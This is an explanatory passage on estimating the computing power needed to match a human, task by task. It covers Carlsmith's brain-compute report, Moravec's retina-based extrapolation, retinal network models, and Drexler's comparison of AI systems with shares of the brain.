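# Estimating human-equivalent computing power task by task

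## What does it mean to estimate human-equivalent computing power task by task?

Human-equivalent computing power is the amount of computation a machine would need to do what a person can do. People want this figure mostly for forecasting. They can look up when that much computing power became affordable, or extrapolate to when it will, and treat the date as one piece of evidence about when machines might do human work. Most published figures are based on the brain, using either counts of neurons and the junctions between them or the energy the brain uses, converted into computer operations. The task-by-task method starts instead from what people do.

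It has three steps. One lists the tasks that people can perform, such as recognising a face, following a conversation or tying a shoelace. One works out how much computing power a machine needs for each task, at the speed and to the standard of a person. Then one combines the costs into a single figure. In the simplest version that figure is a sum:

C = Σ cᵢ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here n is the number of tasks on the list, cᵢ is the computing power needed to do task i at human speed and quality, and C is the total for a person. Adding the cᵢ is the simplest way to get C, but it isn't obviously right, because many tasks share work, such as seeing, and nobody does every task at once.

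One term of the sum might be the computing power needed to recognise images. EfficientNet-B2, a program that labels photographs, performs about 1e9 (a 1 followed by nine zeros) arithmetic operations per picture. People can recognise roughly ten images a second, so a machine would need 1e9 × 10 = 1e10 operations per second to keep pace with them. These figures come from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the fullest survey of the subject. Carlsmith doubts that the program matches human vision, because it sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, while people plausibly know more than 10,000, including very particular ones such as a certain mug.

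That doubt shows why "task" needs a definition. A task here is a specified relation between inputs and outputs, with a time limit and a standard of quality. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading an English description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. Another is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's. A shorter time limit requires more computing power. If a program took 3.6e18 operations to solve the software problem, it would need to run at 1e15 operations per second to finish in an hour, but only about 4e13 to finish in a day.

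By design, the definition counts a machine as performing the task if it produces the right outputs from the inputs, whether or not it is conscious or works at all like a brain. For tasks that need a body, Carlsmith counts only the computation that would replace the brain's part.

### Operations, rates and training

The unit of computation here is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for scientific work. A FLOP count is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a rate. When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 graphics chip, of the kind that AI developers use, cost about $10,000 and could perform up to about 1e14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4e17 FLOP/s.

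People often confuse an amount of computation (FLOP) with a rate (FLOP/s), partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either. For example, creating the language model GPT-3 took roughly 1e23 FLOP, and one estimate for the brain is 1e16 FLOP/s. A machine running at that rate would perform 1e23 FLOP in under four months. A typical mistake is to compare the two figures directly and conclude that the model used ten million times more computation than a brain.

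The same slip obscures a more important difference, between running a system and creating it. Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished system uses to do a task at human speed and quality. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to create the system by machine learning, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. Training runs the system over and over, so it takes far more compute than a single use. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, another image classifier, which takes about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Every cᵢ in the formula is running compute. A total of 1e15 FLOP/s would therefore indicate how large a computer a human-level system could run on if somebody had the software, but it would not directly measure how hard the software is to get.

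FLOP/s also measure only arithmetic speed. A computer must store information and move it to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and those circuits sit idle if either storage or data transfer falls short. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every connection, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step.

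A machine can match estimates of the brain's speed but fall far short of its memory. Ten V100 chips perform 1e15 FLOP/s, which is near the middle of the brain estimates that Carlsmith finds plausible. But if each of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take about 3,000 to 30,000 of those chips. Some writers therefore estimate speed and memory separately. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing capacity of whole civilisations, puts the brain at 1e15 bytes of memory and 1e16 FLOP/s of processing. One of the oldest estimates for a human task gave a figure for memory but not for speed. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) recounts that Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that a machine with about a gigabit of storage could pass for human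 in a five-minute conversation 30% of the time.

Carlsmith deals with the problem by assuming that memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data can move) are ample enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, but not absurdly ample. Without the second condition, a machine could store a giant table with an answer for every possible input and would need hardly any arithmetic. The task-by-task method needs the same assumption, so its total, like his estimate, does not show that any particular computer with enough FLOP/s could do the work.

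### Enough, least and equivalent

"How much computing power matches a person?" can mean at least three things: how much is enough, what the least possible amount is, or how much is equivalent to a brain. Carlsmith separates these with an analogy. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and uses the bridge already there to estimate how many bricks it will take. If the old bridge is brick, the builder can count the bricks. If it is steel, the builder can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel. Either way, the builder may end up confident that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough, but won't know the minimum, because the estimate is based on one bridge and no theory of how efficient bridges can get.

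If a program performs a task to a human standard, the computing power it uses is enough for that task. It may also be more than the task needs, because a leaner program might do the same job with a tenth as much, and the history of software has many such cases. The sum of these measurements across tasks is therefore at best a sufficient amount of computing power, not necessarily the minimum. If the list leaves out tasks that people can do, the sum may not be sufficient.

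Finding the least computing power a task requires would mean knowing the best algorithm that could exist for it. Carlsmith compares this to asking how many FLOP/s superintelligent aliens would use for the job, and he does not try to answer. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources. If he is right, a good estimate of the brain's computing power is also close to the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith reports the suggestion without investigating it.

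Equivalence is the hardest of these ideas to define. One cannot say how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge without knowing what the comparison is for. The same difficulty arises with machines that engineers understand completely, so it does not come from any mystery about brains. Carlsmith's example is the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the game *Donkey Kong*. The number of FLOP/s needed to play the game the way that chip does depends on whether one imitates every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the chip's overall design, and no level is inherently the right one.

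Readers of brain estimates easily confuse these meanings. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) presents Carlsmith's work as an attempt to estimate the computation "being performed in a human brain", a claim of equivalence that he was careful not to make. The difference matters for forecasts. If a machine must match a brain's 1e15 FLOP/s, then one with 1e14 FLOP/s falls short, but if 1e15 is merely enough, the smaller machine might still be sufficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* is more careful. It uses "brain-equivalent" as a unit of reference and doesn't claim that this many FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

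Carlsmith's target also differs from the sum in the formula. He looks for enough computing power for a machine to perform any one task the brain can perform, so the most demanding task sets the figure. The sum over all tasks must be at least that large, and could be much larger.

### Four routes through the brain

Carlsmith's report covers four ways of getting a figure from the brain, and they are the main rivals to a list of tasks.

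The mechanistic method, on which Carlsmith puts most weight, estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The brain has about 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 signals through synapses per second. In a very simple model, each signal adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per signal for complications, such as the way synapses change as a person learns, gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range. The method's weak point is that nobody has shown exactly how much of the biology a model can safely ignore. In a 2008 study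 of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 1e43 FLOP/s.

The functional method starts with the computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec's well-known estimate starts from the retina. Carlsmith also works through a version for the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, using the image classifier described above. In his middle case, he supposes that human-level image recognition would take 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, or 1e12 FLOP/s, and that the job occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the job uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the whole brain. Dividing 1e12 by that share gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the brain. Other guesses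 give answers from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledges that these inputs are made up. Like the task-by-task method, this calculation starts from the measured computation of a real program, but it also relies on a brain share, the estimated fraction of the brain's resources that the task uses. That fraction is hard to determine even in principle, because the same tissue carries many kinds of signal. In mice, for instance, neurons in the visual cortex also respond to the animal's own movements.

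The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so a computer with the brain's energy supply and temperature could not exceed about 7e21 FLOP/s. This limit may not apply to the brain, because the brain does not have to work by ordinary FLOPs, and in theory a computation can erase almost nothing. Carlsmith finds a simpler argument more convincing, which is that the brain's parts waste a great deal of energy. A single firing of a neuron in the cortex releases more than a billion times the Landauer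 minimum. It would be surprising if such wasteful parts did more than one FLOP's worth of useful work for each Landauer minimum of energy they used.

The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information, assuming that a well-designed system would not have far more of either capacity than the other lets it use. Christiano roughly estimates that the brain has less bandwidth than a V100 chip, which would suggest 1e14 FLOP/s or less. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, treats signals through synapses as steps in a search through a network, a standard test for supercomputers. It converts these steps to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in existing machines, and gets about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred, and Carlsmith, who had not checked either, gives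 them little weight.

Overall, he considers estimates between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 is required at less than 10%. He is a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, and he warns that his sample may have leaned towards people sympathetic to low figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his 1e15 unchanged as the FLOP/s for one human-like mind.

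### Why start from tasks?

All of these routes are limited by how little we know about how the brain works. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard techniques of neuroscience on a simulated 6502 chip, where they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting structure in the data but could not work out in a meaningful way how the chip processes information.

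A list of tasks avoids this problem. One can measure how many operations a chess program performs each second without any theory of what happens in a grandmaster's head. But the method requires that someone has already built a machine that does the task well, and someone has to decide which tasks to include.

That may be why estimates from a full list are so hard to find. None of the estimates in Carlsmith's review of the literature is a sum over a complete set of human tasks. The best-known estimates based on abilities start with the computing power needed for a few of them and scale up to the whole brain. Moravec, Ralph Merkle and Ray Kurzweil all used this approach, as did Eric Drexler with modern AI systems. Moravec also published figures for separate tasks. According to *Natural Language Processing* (1996), he estimated that following a white line in perfect light takes about 1 million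 instructions per second and grandmaster chess takes 10,000 million. But he got his figure for the whole brain by scaling up his figure for the retina, not by adding up figures for separate tasks.

The most similar recent work is *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation in which each task takes a different amount of computing power to run. These amounts are assumed rather than measured, and they vary by a factor of a billion. For the hardest tasks, *GATE* starts with Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, raises it on the assumption that the brain is unusually efficient, and settles on 1e24 FLOP per year, or about 3e16 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 either way. With a range that wide, a few of the most demanding tasks would make up nearly all of any total, and *GATE* bases its figure for those tasks on an estimate of the brain.

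## How did Moravec get from the retina to the whole brain?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass signals through three kinds of intermediate neuron to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the retina at about 100 million neurons and the optic nerve at about a million fibres. He took each fibre to report on one patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). He also took the retina to process about ten images a second. That left the cost of a single detection, which he put at 100 computer instructions:

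1e6 fibres × 100 instructions per detection × 10 detections per second = 1e9 instructions per second

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that:

1e9 × 1e5 = 1e14 instructions per second

An instruction is one step of a program and is not necessarily a FLOP, so this figure is only roughly comparable with estimates in FLOP/s.

### Where the numbers come from

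The figure of 100 comes from robot vision. Moravec had spent years writing programs that let robots steer by camera. Like the retina, these programs have to detect edges and movement, and he knew how many instructions that took. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, quotes him as saying that one detection needs at least 100 instructions even in efficient software. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, raised this to "a few hundred" but still put the retina at just over 1e9 instructions per second. This is an example of the functional method because he estimated what a good program would need to deliver the same information as the retina, without counting what happens inside it. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts whom Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate.

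The rate of ten images a second is less certain. People stop seeing separate frames above roughly that speed, but Carlsmith points out that Moravec acknowledged people can still notice a light flickering at up to about 50 flashes a second. At 50 detections per second, matching the retina would take 5e9 instructions per second.

The size of the retina matters more. Moravec put the weight of its processing circuitry at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier, and he rounded that up to 100,000. Carlsmith found a figure of 0.4 grams in a 2010 book by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who assumed the retina covers 2,500 square millimetres. Moravec had described it as less than a centimetre square, which is 100 square millimetres. With Sarpeshkar's weight, the brain is only about 4,000 times heavier, and the same calculation gives 4e12 instead of 1e14. Moravec called the step from retina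 to brain "a risky extrapolation".

Moravec did offer one check, from chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that made it equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3e12 instructions per second, about 1/30 of his figure for a person. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) argues that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the two estimates agree. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If it was 1/3,000, the same calculation would give about 1e16 instructions per second for the whole brain.

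### Functions missing from the calculation

Edges and motion are only part of what the retina reports. Carlsmith lists several other functions that neuroscientists have catalogued:

- Some ganglion cells anticipate motion. They fire near the leading edge of a moving object, although delays in the light-sensitive cells ought to make them lag behind it.
- After a regular series of flashes, the retina can signal that an expected flash is missing.
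- It adapts to the light. Brightness varies by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, while the firing of a neuron covers only about two.
- It suppresses vision during the rapid eye movements called saccades, when the image sweeps across it for tens of milliseconds.

Moravec's total is therefore incomplete, but it doesn't follow that it is far too low. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, argues that one fairly simple model, with different settings, accounts for most of what the roughly 40 types of ganglion cell do. In its basic form the model has two steps:

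Bᵢ = Σ Kᵢ × S

G = Σ wᵢ × N(Bᵢ)

Here S is the brightness at each nearby point over the last fraction of a second. Each bipolar cell (one of the intermediate neurons) multiplies these values by its own set of weights, Kᵢ, and adds them up to get Bᵢ. The function N typically passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The ganglion cell then adds up the results, weighting each bipolar cell by wᵢ, to produce its response, G. Meister adds similar terms for amacrine cells, another type of neuron, to explain motion anticipation. He gives similar explanations for cells that respond to movement in only one direction and for cells that respond when an object moves against its background.

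All of this takes little arithmetic. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so Moravec's 100 instructions would cover about 50 weights. A realistic cell may well need more, especially since its weights cover time as well as space, but many ganglion cells can share the computation done for one bipolar cell. Adapting to light takes extra computation, because the cell's sensitivity has to change with recent exposure. Meister told Carlsmith that a simple model captures this too, and he did not expect it to change the total much. On this view, the missing functions raise Moravec's figure, but there is little reason to expect them to raise it ten-thousandfold.

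### Network models of the retina

Neural networks trained to imitate ganglion cells need far more computation than this. Carlsmith calculated how much two of them use. Both were trained on natural scenes, which are harder to model than the spots and bars used in older experiments.

The first, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), is a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. It predicts the firing of salamander ganglion cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, where 1 would be a perfect match. The retina's reliability is about 0.8, so the network came fairly close to the best possible score.

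The network uses about 2e10 FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second. The early layers use most of this compute, and any number of cells can share them, so the compute per cell depends on how many cells one assumes. With the 5 to 15 cells recorded in a typical experiment, each needs about 2e9 FLOP/s. If the network served 2,500 cells, one for each point of its 50 × 50 input image, each would need about 1e7 FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses the lower figure, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells, while the higher figure would give 2e15 FLOP/s. He says he does not have a clear idea which number of cells is right.

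The second model, by Batty and colleagues (2017), is a two-layer recurrent network, which means it takes its previous state as an input. It predicts the firing of primate ganglion cells and captures about 80% of the explainable variance (the part of a cell's behaviour that doesn't vary randomly between repeats of the same stimulus). Each prediction covers 0.83 milliseconds and takes about 1e5 FLOP, mostly to connect a 31 × 31 patch of image to 50 artificial neurons. At 1,200 predictions a second, that comes to about 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith attributes the whole network's computation to a single cell and gets 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina. This is probably an overestimate for this model, because several cells shared the network.

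The two results differ by a factor of ten mainly because the recurrent network makes 1,200 predictions a second, while the convolutional network, which works in steps of 10 milliseconds, makes 100. On Carlsmith's assumptions, both use about 1e5 FLOP per cell per step. Moravec allowed 100 instructions per step and ten steps a second. So both networks do about a thousand times more work per output than his program, and they produce outputs 10 to 120 times as often.

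These networks are also incomplete. They take small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes, they don't adapt to changes in lighting, and they model cells one at a time, although the brain may use patterns in how cells fire together. Salamander cells may also be a poor guide to human ones. All of this could increase the computing power needed.

Research published in 2025 gives some support to both sides. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, reports that two layers often suffice for still images that flash on and off, but that moving natural scenes seem to need at least three. It finds that deep networks are the most successful models so far but are hard to interpret. This matters for an estimate of computing power, since nobody can tell how much of a network's arithmetic is superfluous without knowing what the arithmetic is for. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion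 Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) applies another kind of network, which describes how a cell's state changes continuously over time, to salamander recordings from Maheswaranathan and colleagues, again in steps of 10 milliseconds. Meister, by contrast, thinks the simple model already explains most phenomena of interest, even though it treats each neuron as a single point and ignores what happens in its branches.

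### Predicting spikes and doing the cell's job

Some of the gap between Moravec's figure and the networks' exists because the programs perform different tasks. An edge-finding program only has to locate edges, while a program that predicts a cell's spikes (the electrical pulses it sends down the optic nerve) has to calculate how strongly the cell will fire at every moment, for any image, including quirks in its firing that may make no difference to what a person sees.

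Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He doubted that this was enough to reproduce a real neuron, because a neuron can fire as often as 1,000 times a second with precise timing. But his estimate was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, so the relevant figure is a million instructions per second for each group.

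A computer chip shows how large the difference can be. The V100 graphics chip has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume that imitating it takes one FLOP per transistor per cycle, or 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip can perform only about 1e14 FLOP/s, so Carlsmith calculates that imitating its parts would take about 200,000 times more computation than the chip itself delivers. The brain may not have a similar gap, but the example makes one of that size easier to believe.

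EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier described earlier, is a more direct comparison. It uses half as many FLOP/s as the salamander network, although its images are in colour and contain about 60 times as many numbers. It must do at least some of the retina's work, such as detecting edges, and it also names the object. Carlsmith therefore suspects that the retina networks use more computation than the retina's task requires. Their designers wanted to predict spikes accurately and had no particular reason to keep the networks small.

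Much of what the optic nerve carries may never be used. Meister estimates that perception extracts about 10 bits per second from the image, although the eye's colour-sensitive cells can take in about 1e9 bits per second. A machine can't skip the rest, because no one knows in advance which details will matter. But it could lose much of the spike pattern and still see just as well.

The networks may instead need so much computation because ganglion cells really are complicated. Sarpeshkar used a different method and got an intermediate figure of about 1e10 FLOP/s. He assumed at least one multiplication for each of the retina's roughly 1e9 synapses, 12 times a second. Carlsmith notes that Sarpeshkar says little to justify these assumptions.

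### Volume or neuron count?

Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina to the whole brain, and the result depends on whether the two are compared by neuron count or by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 1e13. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much bigger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose to 1e14.

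Anders Sandberg challenged the switch in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and Clemmensen, 1998), a set of responses to the 1998 paper published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He argued that volumes are not comparable when the tissues have different structures and work under different constraints. He preferred to compare neuron counts, and estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This must be a slip, because a smaller multiplier gives a smaller answer. Multiplying Moravec's 1e9 for the retina by Sandberg's ratios gives 1e12 to 1e13, so by Sandberg's argument the total was too large.

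Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, since both take the same amount of material and energy. He therefore expected evolution to maximize useful computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He suggested that a neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

The cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and is important for movement, gives some support to Moravec here. According to Carlsmith, it contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and it uses less than 10% of its energy. If computing power followed neuron count, the cerebellum would do about four-fifths of the brain's computing. Yet there are reports of people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence is only mildly affected. Other researchers dispute some of these reports, and many such people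 have serious trouble with movement.

Carlsmith tried five ways of scaling up, and applied each of them to all three retina figures. Mass and volume give the same range:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec (1e9) | From Maheswaranathan and colleagues (1e13) | From Batty and colleagues (1e14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
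| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

The results run from 1e12 to 1e20, a factor of a hundred million. The choice of scaling accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the choice of retina estimate accounts for the other 100,000. Sandberg and Moravec were therefore arguing about scaling, the smaller of the two uncertainties. Carlsmith treats the network results as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than his main range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, partly because he is very unsure what it would take to run such networks for a whole retina.

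### Is the retina typical?

Every row of that table depends on the assumption that a piece of retina does about as much computing as a similar piece of brain. Sandberg doubted this as well. The retina is highly optimised, repeats the same circuit many times, and has to be flat to do its job. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which could make it considerably more powerful. He made a rough alternative estimate from the cortex itself. He assumed 1e8 small columns of neurons, each connected to 1% of the others, which makes 1e14 links. With 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, the total is 1e16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

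Moravec rejected this kind of count because he thought the finished computation mattered, not the amount of switching behind it. He conceded that the retina is not typical of the brain, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. But he thought the bias could go either way. His total would be too high if evolution packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, which it may have done because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent. His total would be too low if the rest of the brain, free of those restrictions, evolved better designs.

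The researchers Carlsmith asked about scaling up from the retina, who study it themselves, were fairly sympathetic to the idea. The retina is complex, with more than 100 types of neuron and most of the known chemical messengers. But it changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and its signals mostly flow in one direction, whereas the cortex is full of loops. The difference in learning seems more serious, because a person's abilities depend heavily on learning and edge detection hardly does. There may also be a selection effect. Meister attributes much of the success of retina research to the retina being self-contained, with clearly defined inputs and outputs. Those properties also make it easy to write a program that does the same job, and most of the brain lacks them.

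Two other writers also scaled up from part of the nervous system to the whole brain. Ralph Merkle's 1989 estimate used the retina too, with a method that Carlsmith describes as broadly similar to Moravec's. Ray Kurzweil started from computer models of the cerebellum and of the regions that work out where a sound is coming from. His examples reduce the dependence on vision, but choosing a scaling factor is especially awkward for the cerebellum, because the whole brain has about 1.25 times as many neurons as the cerebellum but about 10 times its mass.

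## What did Drexler learn by comparing AI tasks with shares of the brain?

Moravec had only a few hand-written programs to compare with nervous tissue. By the mid-2010s, engineers had trained neural networks that labelled photographs, transcribed speech and translated sentences about as well as people did on standard tests. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) used three of these systems to argue that a computer within a laboratory's budget probably had more raw computing capacity than a human brain. The report, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mostly deals with AI as a collection of separate services. The argument about the brain is in the last of its 40 chapters.

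His yardstick is a machine that performs 1e15 FLOP/s. NVIDIA introduced one with almost exactly that capacity in 2017, at a price of $150,000. For each task he compares two fractions:

R = b / m

Here m is the fraction of the machine's 1e15 FLOP/s that a program needs to do the task at human speed, b is the fraction of the brain that the same task uses, and R is the number of brains the machine equals. Suppose a task takes 0.01% of the machine and 1% of the brain. The machine could run 10,000 copies of the task at once and the brain only 100, so the machine equals 100 brains.

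A high R means that the brain needs few FLOP/s, because the estimate for the brain is 1e15 divided by R. An R of 100, for example, puts the brain at 1e13 FLOP/s. Dividing the FLOP/s the program uses by the brain share gives the same answer, so this is another case of the functional method.

Drexler prefers fractions because they compare machines with machines and brains with brains, so he never has to decide how many FLOP a signal between neurons is worth. He also thinks the fractions roughly allow for limits on memory and data transfer, since similar programs run into similar limits. That is true only if the programs use the machine about equally well. If a program keeps a tenth of the arithmetic circuits busy, it occupies ten times as much of the machine as its FLOP count suggests, and R falls tenfold.

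### Speech, images and translation

The speech system was Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which could match or beat people at transcribing spoken English and Mandarin. It needed about 1e9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker, or a millionth of the machine's capacity. Drexler supposed that the parts of the cortex involved in hearing and understanding speech make up at least 1% of the brain, and that a task equivalent to the system's would use a tenth of those parts. That gives a brain share of 0.01 × 0.1 = 1e-3, and R = 1e-3 / 1e-6 = 1,000.

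For images, Drexler used Google's Inception design, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. He put the visual cortex at more than 10% of the brain and guessed that this kind of processing would take about 1% of the visual cortex, which again gives a share of 1e-3 of the brain.

Google's translation system needed the most computing power, about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. Drexler thought a person might use as much as 1% of their brain's activity on the part of translation that the system does. He counted vocabulary, syntax and idiom in that part, but not any broader understanding of the text.

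| Task | Running cost (FLOP/s) | Fraction of machine | Brain share | Brains per machine | Implied figure for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 1e9 | 1e-6 | 1e-3 | 1,000 | 1e12 |
| Classifying images | 1e10 | 1e-5 | 1e-3 | 100 | 1e13 |
| Translating sentences | 1e11 | 1e-4 | 1e-2 | 100 | 1e13 |

As a check, Drexler put Moravec's retina-based estimate on the same scale. Moravec's figure of 1e14 instructions per second for the brain would make the machine equivalent to about ten brains. Drexler thought the true number was probably above 100, because a working retina is presumably more active than an average piece of brain of the same size.

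All of his results therefore lie between 10 and 1,000, and he concluded that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. He did not claim that anyone had the software to use that capacity. His conclusion depends only on a rough lower limit for the share of the brain each task uses. For the machine to have less capacity than the brain, the speech task would have to use less than a millionth of the brain's activity. If activity were spread evenly, a millionth would be about 100,000 of the brain's 1e11 neurons, and the limits for images and translation would be about 1 million and 10 million neurons. Drexler found it implausible that so many substantial abilities could all use so little of the brain.

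Drexler's figures for the brain are low compared with most others. Kurzweil's estimate makes Drexler's reference machine worth a tenth of a brain. The levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom considered for simulating a brain make the machine worth 1, 1e-3 and 1e-7 of a brain. They were asking what it takes to copy the brain's workings as well as its results.

Drexler also estimated that training took about 1e19 FLOP for the image and speech systems and 1e21 FLOP for translation. His machine would take under three hours to train an image or speech system and about 12 days to train a translation system, while people need months or years to learn the same skills. But he acknowledged that these networks needed enormous amounts of data and did not generalise well. None of this affects R, which depends only on the computation needed to run a system.

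### What is a brain share a share of?

Nobody has measured the brain share for any of these tasks, though anyone can measure how much computation a program uses. Drexler defines this share in terms of "immediate neural activity", meaning whatever the brain is doing at a given moment that could contribute to a task. The share is the activity a neural system would need to do the machine's task, divided by the whole brain's activity at that moment.

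The definition is hypothetical because no part of the brain does exactly what Inception does. An image network and the human visual system first extract similar features, such as edges, but their later stages are less and less alike. Even the brain's early stages receive feedback from later ones and signals about what the person is attending to. Drexler admits this and asks readers to try a range of values for the share of the brain and see which they find plausible. For the parts of early vision that most resemble an image network, he thinks it would be hard to argue for a share below 0.001 or above 0.1.

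Because R is a simple quotient, an error in the brain share passes straight through to the answer. If the true share is a tenth of the guess, the machine is worth a tenth as many brains and the brain needs ten times as many FLOP/s. For the image classifier, with its cost fixed at 1e10 FLOP/s, the possibilities look like this:

| Brain share | Brains per machine | Implied figure for the brain (FLOP/s) |
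|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1e11 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1e12 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1e13 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1e14 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1e15 |

Drexler chose 0.1%, the bottom of his plausible range and the figure least favorable to his argument. He also based his shares on the volume of cortex involved, ignoring that the brain is more active in the regions a task needs. Accounting for that activity would raise the shares and make the machine equivalent to even more brains.

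Leaving out learning, by contrast, could make Drexler's estimate too low. He counted only immediate neural activity, which excludes the formation of long-term memories, and the networks he used do not learn while they run. People do, and Carlsmith argues that a figure for everything the brain can do has to include learning. Including it may not change the estimate much. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured estimates based on the standard way of training neural networks, which would roughly double the computing power needed to run one.

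### Carlsmith's visual-cortex estimate

Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex descends partly from Drexler's. It follows a suggestion by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, whose analysis had drawn on Drexler's work. Carlsmith's classifier, EfficientNet-B2, costs the same 1e10 FLOP/s as Drexler's figure for Inception, so the two calculations are easy to compare. His can be written as:

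brain = (1e10 × q) / (s × v)

In this formula, q is the correction for reaching human quality (100 in his middle case), s is the fraction of the visual cortex that does the task (1%), and v is the fraction of the brain that is visual cortex (1% to 10%).

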